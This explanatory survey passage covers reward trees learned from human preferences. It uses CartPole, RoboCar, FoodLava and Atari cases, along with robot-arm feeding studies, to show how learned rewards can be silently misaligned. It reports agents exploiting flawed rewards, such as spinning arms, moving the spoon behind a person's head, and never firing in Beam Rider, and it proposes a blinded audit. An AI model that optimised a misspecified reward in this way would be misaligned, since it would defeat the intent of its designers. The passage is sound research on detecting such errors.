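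A trace shows real examples but doesn't name the feature they share. The reader has to guess it, which is hard because two frames from a game usually differ in many ways. Showing only the two ends also leaves out the images near the boundary, where the node's choice is least certain and mistakes are easiest to make. Neither display includes the leaf rewards, so the reader also needs the tree diagram.

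### How size and depth affect reading

A tree's depth is the maximum number of tests a reader has to follow for one prediction, and its number of leaves determines how much there is to read in total. The longest path in a tree with 17 leaves has at least five tests, and it has 16 if the tree is as lopsided as possible.

Kalra and Brown found their depth-4 tree for the digits 0 to 9 hard to read, although it has only 16 leaves, one fewer than the Chase tree. Its top node seems to separate upright shapes from rounded ones, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s go to either side depending on the handwriting, so neither branch corresponds to a fixed set of digits. The nodes below divide the upright shapes by the spread of their vertical edges and the rounded ones by the form of their curves, and some nodes near the bottom specialise in particular digits. Kalra and Brown could see these trends in the traces,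 but not exactly how the tree routes its inputs. They conclude that deeper trees are harder to interpret.

The comparison with the Chase tree suggests that depth is only part of the problem. A reader can remember "altitude below 50" while moving to the next test, but "rather more upright than round" is harder to remember, and after four such tests it is difficult to say what kind of image is left.

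Readability is also hard to measure in work on tree policies. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate neural networks. They remove branches, rerun the policy to check that it still performs well enough, and record every accepted edit. On a version of Lunar Lander, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32, though scores varied widely between episodes. They measure interpretability by the number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are clearer. They call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

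The same procedure would take more computation with a reward tree, because testing a pruned reward means training an agent on it, or at least planning with it again, whereas a pruned policy can be tested just by running it.

### Studies with readers

The best evidence that people can use trees of this kind comes from a small study of policies. Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants three models for balancing a pole on a cart: a discretized tree, a decision list (a chain of if-then rules) and a neural network. The researchers had simplified the network by removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to zeros and ones. For each model, participants worked out which action it would choose in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

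Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the simplified network and finished significantly faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The comparison therefore used an easier version of the network, which strengthens the result. But Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many answers were correct, so participants may have been quick and confident but wrong.

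In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) designed a study that measures understanding and trust separately. Participants first see states from Atari games and use a readable policy, such as a tree, to infer the agent's action. They then watch pairs of clips, one played by the original network and one by the readable policy, and rate how much they trust each agent. Only the first task tests understanding, since people can easily trust a policy they have misread. The trees split on 16 unnamed features extracted by a neural network, so Qian and colleagues use a language model to describe the policies in words. The account of trajectory 191 in Chase didn't need a language model because its rules already used terms like distance and altitude.

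No published study appears to have tested how well people can read a reward tree. Saulières includes Bewley and Lecue's trees among interpretable reward functions, but describes their structure rather than how well people read them. In 2022, Bewley and colleagues planned to evaluate their explanations with people in the aircraft tasks. They stressed that their own preference for positive rewards was anecdotal.

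Results from policy trees may not carry over to reward trees, because a leaf of a reward tree gives only the value of a step, not the action the agent will take, as a leaf of a policy tree does. In the Chase tree, for example, distances of 40 and 20 earn the same reward, but whether the agent will settle at 40 also depends on the other leaves and on how the jet moves. A useful study would therefore ask readers to predict the behaviour of an agent trained on the tree, and check their answers against what it does.

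## Errors that the leaves expose and errors that they hide

Some reward trees have minor faults, such as the leaf in the Chase tree that rests on a single step, and Bewley and Lecue fixed two others too early. Researchers found serious errors in five more trees by inspecting them. Bewley and Lecue found errors in two trees fitted to the answers of their 62 survey participants. Kalra and Brown found errors in the other three, one fitted to an oracle's labels and two fitted to a public set of preferences over Atari games.

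### The missing rule in CartPole

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Kalra and Brown's oracle gave a step 1 point if the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the middle of the track, and 0 otherwise. The trajectories came from a random policy, which soon drops the pole. The pole had usually fallen long before the cart passed 2.4 units, so the step would have scored 0 wherever the cart was. An oracle that ignored the cart's position would have given nearly the same labels, so the data contained almost no evidence for the position rule.

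The tree has two inputs, so Kalra and Brown could draw each node's routing probability as a heatmap, with cart position on one axis and pole angle on the other. The routing depends mostly on the angle. Small angles lead to a reward of 1, but the heatmaps show no boundary at the ends of the permitted track.

They then tested agents from two starting positions, one near the middle of the track and one between 2.35 and 2.45, at the limit. The table gives the mean score, out of a possible 200, for ten agents. The last column shows the mean of only the middle half of the scores.

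| Reward used in training | Start in the middle | Start at the edge | Start at the edge, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Tree, maximum path | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |

The agents trained on learned rewards balanced the pole when they started from the edge, but they did not stay on the permitted track. The neural network's higher mean of 20.7 comes from a few unusually good scores, since the middle half of its scores is no better than the trees'.

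Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, by analogy with a silent bug in a program. The reward function is wrong, but the agent behaves well under the conditions tested. Keeping the pole up is a good substitute for the whole task as long as the cart starts in the middle, so an ordinary test of the agent would not have revealed the error.

### The corridor in RoboCar and the upper third of FoodLava

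The top of the RoboCar tree is sensible. It gives the highest reward within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. Further out, it penalises the car for leaving a corridor between −1.64 and 1.68 on the vertical axis. But inside that corridor, it rewards the car for facing away from the goal, with the goal more than about 2.15 radians (123 degrees) to either side of the car's heading.

Bewley and Lecue trace both rules to the pilot agent's trajectories. The car always started at vertical position 0, facing right, while the goal appeared at random. Goals on the right were easier to reach, so in most successful trajectories the car went straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. The rule about facing away came from the obstacles. In many successful trajectories the car first turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while in many failed ones it drove directly at the goal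 and then stayed against an obstacle for many steps. So far from the goal, a step spent facing it was more likely to belong to a bad trajectory than to a good one.

The two bearing thresholds, −2.15 and 2.18, are almost symmetrical around zero, which suggests a real pattern in the data. Bewley and Lecue could not explain another split, at −0.676, and put it down to chance. A better tree would have penalised collisions directly. The inputs included an indicator of contact with an obstacle, but the problematic splits used bearing, possibly because the participants had not penalised collisions consistently.

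Agents trained on this tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. By episode 50 of one run, the agent had learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards. It then explored less and mostly settled for moderate rewards elsewhere. It visited the goal more often until around episode 700 of 1,000, then less often.

In FoodLava, the survey's tree gave a large reward to the entire upper third of the maze, although the food fills only one corner. The agent got through most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. The tree fitted to an oracle's labels on the same trajectories had a milder error, in which its best leaf extended a little below the food and agents sometimes stopped there.

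### Missing bricks and a yellow flash

In Breakout, the player earns points when the ball hits a brick. Kalra and Brown's traces show that their tree instead rewards frames in which many bricks are missing, with no sign that it detects hits. Hits and missing bricks are easy to confuse because each brief hit leaves a gap that stays on the screen for the rest of the game, so a high-scoring trajectory contains many frames with gaps.

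An agent has to break bricks to earn the tree's reward, so Kalra and Brown class the error as another silent misalignment. It still had some visible effect, since their agents typically scored lower than agents trained on a neural-network reward. If an agent could prolong the game without hitting anything, it would score no more points but would still earn the tree's reward on every step.

One node in the Beam Rider tree assigns a reward of 1 to frames in which the player seems about to hit an enemy ship, but a reward of 0 to frames with the yellow flash of a destroyed ship. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown conclude that the tree associates the flash with losing a life. Agents trained on the tree moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

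It isn't clear that the flash caused this behaviour. Agents trained on the neural-network reward also hid at one end and never fired. The network may have made the same error about the flash, or the preferences may have favoured survival for some other reason. A four-leaf tree makes it easy to test this by changing the reward of the leaf that contains the flashes and retraining the agent. But if lost lives fall in the same leaf, a higher reward would also encourage the agent to lose lives.

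### How causal confusion arises

A reward tree can reward what merely accompanied good behaviour, an error called causal confusion. This can result from the way the method divides credit or from correlated features in the data.

A simplified numerical version of the FoodLava error shows the effect of dividing credit equally among a trajectory's steps. Suppose nine trajectories reach the upper third of the maze, cross its floor in ten steps each and spend their remaining time in the food. All nine score 0.1 per step, so the floor and the food both average 0.1. A split at the edge of the food would therefore not reduce the squared error, which the algorithm uses to choose splits.

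If we add a trajectory that scores −0.1 per step and spends 30 steps on the floor without reaching the food, the floor's average falls to $(90 \times 0.1 - 30 \times 0.1)/120$, or 0.05, while the food's stays at 0.1. The split now helps, though the floor's reward is still half the food's. Bewley and Lecue therefore recommend rebalancing the data or learning online.

Kalra and Brown's method does not divide scores equally, but its tree still missed the cart's position in CartPole because the data rarely separated a position error from a fallen pole. A better division of credit would not have helped.

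Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in neural-network rewards. They called it *reward misidentification* when a reward predicts unseen comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. An oracle labelled 52,326 comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

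| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward gave its own failed agent a higher return than it gave the agent trained on the true reward, so poor training of the agents does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed had been slightly correlated with success in the data, and the agent reached speeds far beyond those recorded. In most of the data for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

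Removing irrelevant inputs improved reaching almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the error concerned a relevant feature. The reaching result suggests that long feature lists could also cause errors in reward trees. In the aircraft tasks, the algorithm could split on 30 features, while the oracle for Chase used only four.

Bewley and colleagues cite the same study as a reason to keep trees small, but the study tested no trees and its evidence on model size is mixed. Larger networks did worse with few comparisons but steadily better on the feeding task with the largest dataset.

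The study also found that labelling errors made misidentification worse, even in a setting where fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. But Bewley and colleagues' aircraft agents tolerated error rates of about 20%. One possible reason is that their oracle judged new trajectories throughout training, whereas Tien and colleagues collected all the labels before any agent trained on the reward.

### Later work on the same problem

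Later work has confirmed that the problem persists. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks with planted false cues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. When trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water looks like the aim, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

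They also proposed a remedy that ranks all the trajectories and queries those whose rank would be most informative. With synthetic labels, it raised the mean return on a lava-crossing task from 8.70 to 17.65, but each mean comes from five runs, and the statistical evidence across the tasks is weak. Differences between the methods came mainly from how many of the five runs ended with a reward for the wrong goal, so the same procedure can succeed in one run and fail in another. The RoboCar and offline FoodLava errors each come from a single tree, so nobody knows how often they would recur.

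*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes tasks in which a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. In one task, the larger cube was always red during training. With synthetic labels, a standard neural-network reward predicted 98% of unseen comparisons correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. When the model received camera images, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so the model mostly preferred the wrong cube. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 helped the standard methods only a little.

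Giving a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger", did help. With reasons, one version of the method reached 82% after the swap, and 91% when it also had 2,000 comparisons. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Reasons might suit reward trees particularly well, because a person who says "it flew too low" has practically named the feature to split on, but none of the reward-tree methods discussed here uses them.

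The same confusion occurs in reward models that score language models' answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length as an example of a feature that can influence the learned reward without affecting true quality.

### What a readable leaf can conceal

The errors in the RoboCar tree are visible because its rules look strange. A leaf can also be wrong when its rule looks reasonable. Suppose a tree gives a reward of 0.6 to every step within a distance of 1 from the goal and 0 to every other step, but the true reward near the goal depends on speed, which the tree never tests.

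| Speed near the goal | Labelled steps | True reward | Leaf reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 80 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 3 | 20 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Above 3 | 0 | −5 | 0.6 |

The leaf reward of $(80 - 20)/100 = 0.6$ is the correct average for the labelled steps, but it is wrong for every individual step. It also applies to speeds above 3, although no labelled trajectory went that fast near the goal.

An agent that approaches slowly might spend five steps near the goal. An agent that races in might arrive three steps earlier and spend eight steps there, the first at a speed of 4 and the other seven at speeds below 1. The tree gives the slow agent 3.0 and the fast agent 4.8, but their true returns are 5 and $-5 + 7 = 2$, so training on this tree would encourage the wrong approach.

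Printing the number of steps and the range of speeds in each leaf would show that the tree has no data on speeds above 3. The mixture of slow and medium speeds is harder to detect. In staged growth, a leaf's variance may not reveal it, because all steps of a trajectory share the same score. If every trajectory contained four slow steps for each medium one and all the trajectories had similar scores, the variance would be close to zero. The researchers could see that the wide leaf 16 in the Chase tree was a problem only because they could plot the oracle's reward for each step.

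Agents tend to seek out states that the training data lack. Tien and colleagues measured how far two learned rewards for a feeding task were from the true reward, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that agents visited (0.164 against 0.130). A close match on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

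Hard trees have one advantage here, because no state can earn more than the highest leaf. In the feeding task, the reward for a small signed distance kept rising as the spoon moved further behind the mouth. With a hard tree, the reward could not keep rising. If a leaf covered all signed distances below 0.1, the robot would earn the same at the mouth and behind the head, so it would have no incentive to move past the mouth or to avoid doing so. No published experiment has tested reward trees on these tasks.

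A split can also hide which of two correlated features people cared about. If red cubes are always larger in the data, splits on colour and on size fit the labels equally well, but the finished tree might show only one of them, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the other fits just as well. The staged algorithm already scores every candidate split, so it could list the ones that scored close to the chosen split. The available papers don't report such a list.

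The hardest error to notice is a missing input feature. In one feeding experiment, agents succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant features, but only 4.0% when information about the food was missing. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited inputs, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

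A reader can compare a tree with its list of inputs and notice an unused one, such as cart position in CartPole. This check can't expose an input that nobody thought of, since that input is in neither the tree nor the list. Longer lists make such omissions less likely but add irrelevant features, which make causal confusion more likely.

Even a complete list of features may not be enough. In the scratching task, a scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved far enough since the last contact and did not press too hard. The model had the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them this way. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a ready-made "scratched" feature. A tree with suitable features can express such a rule in a few splits, though a greedy search may miss those splits.

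### Can a reader find the error before training?

On their project page, Kalra and Brown describe reward trees as "a kind of alignment debugger tool" that can reveal silent misalignment before any agent is trained. This works only if the displayed rules are the ones the agent will optimise, and the reader knows what the rules should be and can foresee how they will affect behaviour.

The displayed rules are exactly the agent's reward in a hard tree, but not in a soft tree when the agent trains on the soft output. This difference mattered little in CartPole, where the missing rule was evident with both outputs. It matters more in the Atari games, where the soft output gave the best results and readers see only the two ends of each trace.

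The researchers knew the true reward in every task, so they could easily tell what the rules should be. In CartPole, they also knew how they had produced the data, and they warn when describing the set-up that the dataset is biased and may lead to a misaligned reward. They could have predicted the missing rule without looking at the tree. In RoboCar, Bewley and Lecue present the tree as a diagnosis of behaviour that had already gone wrong. This is useful for debugging, but it does not show that anyone would have caught the error in advance.

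A reader can spot some errors without knowing the true reward, such as a rule that rewards a car for facing away from its goal. But a rule can look wrong and do little harm. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the Chase tree's split on closing speed, for example, may even have helped the agent. A reader who rejected every tree with an unexpected split would reject some good ones.

An error's effect on behaviour can be easy or very hard to predict. In FoodLava, a reader can see at once that the agent has no reason to move from the floor to the food. In CartPole, the missing rule is harmless or disastrous depending on where the cart starts, which the tree doesn't show. In RoboCar, the agent often didn't go to the goal, even though the reward is highest there, because the penalties had discouraged it from exploring. Predicting this requires knowledge of the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

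Kalra and Brown point out that the neural-network rewards were also misaligned, which they discovered only by training agents on them. In CartPole, the networks failed when the cart started near the edge, and in Beam Rider, the agents trained on a network never fired. A tree is better than a network here because an attentive reader has some chance of noticing an error in it without training an agent.

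The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, however, because Kalra and Brown's clearest example of early detection comes from CartPole, where a network's reward is also easy to check. The reward has only two inputs, so a heatmap can show it whether a tree or a network computes it. Someone could also check, without training an agent, whether the network still gives a high reward when the pole is upright and the cart is at position 3. These checks become harder as the number of inputs grows, so a short list of rules should have its greatest advantage on tasks with many inputs.

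### A blinded audit

An experiment could settle whether reading a tree reveals errors before training. One team would prepare perhaps 40 datasets and plant a false cue in half of them, much as Chen and colleagues did in their grid worlds. Some cues should be obvious and others subtle, and in a few tasks the inputs should lack a necessary feature. The team would then fit a reward tree and a neural-network reward to each dataset and record which rewards turned out wrong, because a planted cue doesn't always mislead the model and an apparently clean dataset can still mislead it.

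The auditors should have had no part in this work. They would receive a plain description of each task, such as a client might give, but neither the true reward nor any recording of a trained agent. They would not know how many rewards were faulty. One group would read the trees, another would examine the networks with the best available probing tools, and a third would see only summaries of the data. The third group matters because a careful look at the CartPole data alone would have revealed the problem.

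Before any agent trains, each auditor would write down whether the reward is faulty, which rule or omission is to blame, and what an agent trained on it will do. The first team would then train several agents on every reward. It would test them under both ordinary and altered conditions, including starts like the one at the edge of the track, because ordinary conditions alone would not reveal silent misalignment.

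The results should include false alarms as well as errors found, since an auditor who rejects everything finds every error. Suppose 20 of the 40 trees are faulty, and the auditors who read the trees flag 16 of those and wrongly flag four sound ones. That is a good result by itself, but the trees have added almost nothing if auditors with only data summaries flag 15 faulty trees and four sound ones. The predictions about behaviour need separate scores, because an auditor can spot a strange rule and still be wrong about its effects.

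The auditors could also propose repairs, such as deleting the corridor rule in RoboCar, and the team could train new agents on the repaired trees. The team should test these agents under conditions that the auditors had not considered. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on language reward models, warns that a correction identified on one set of audit data may not carry over to another.
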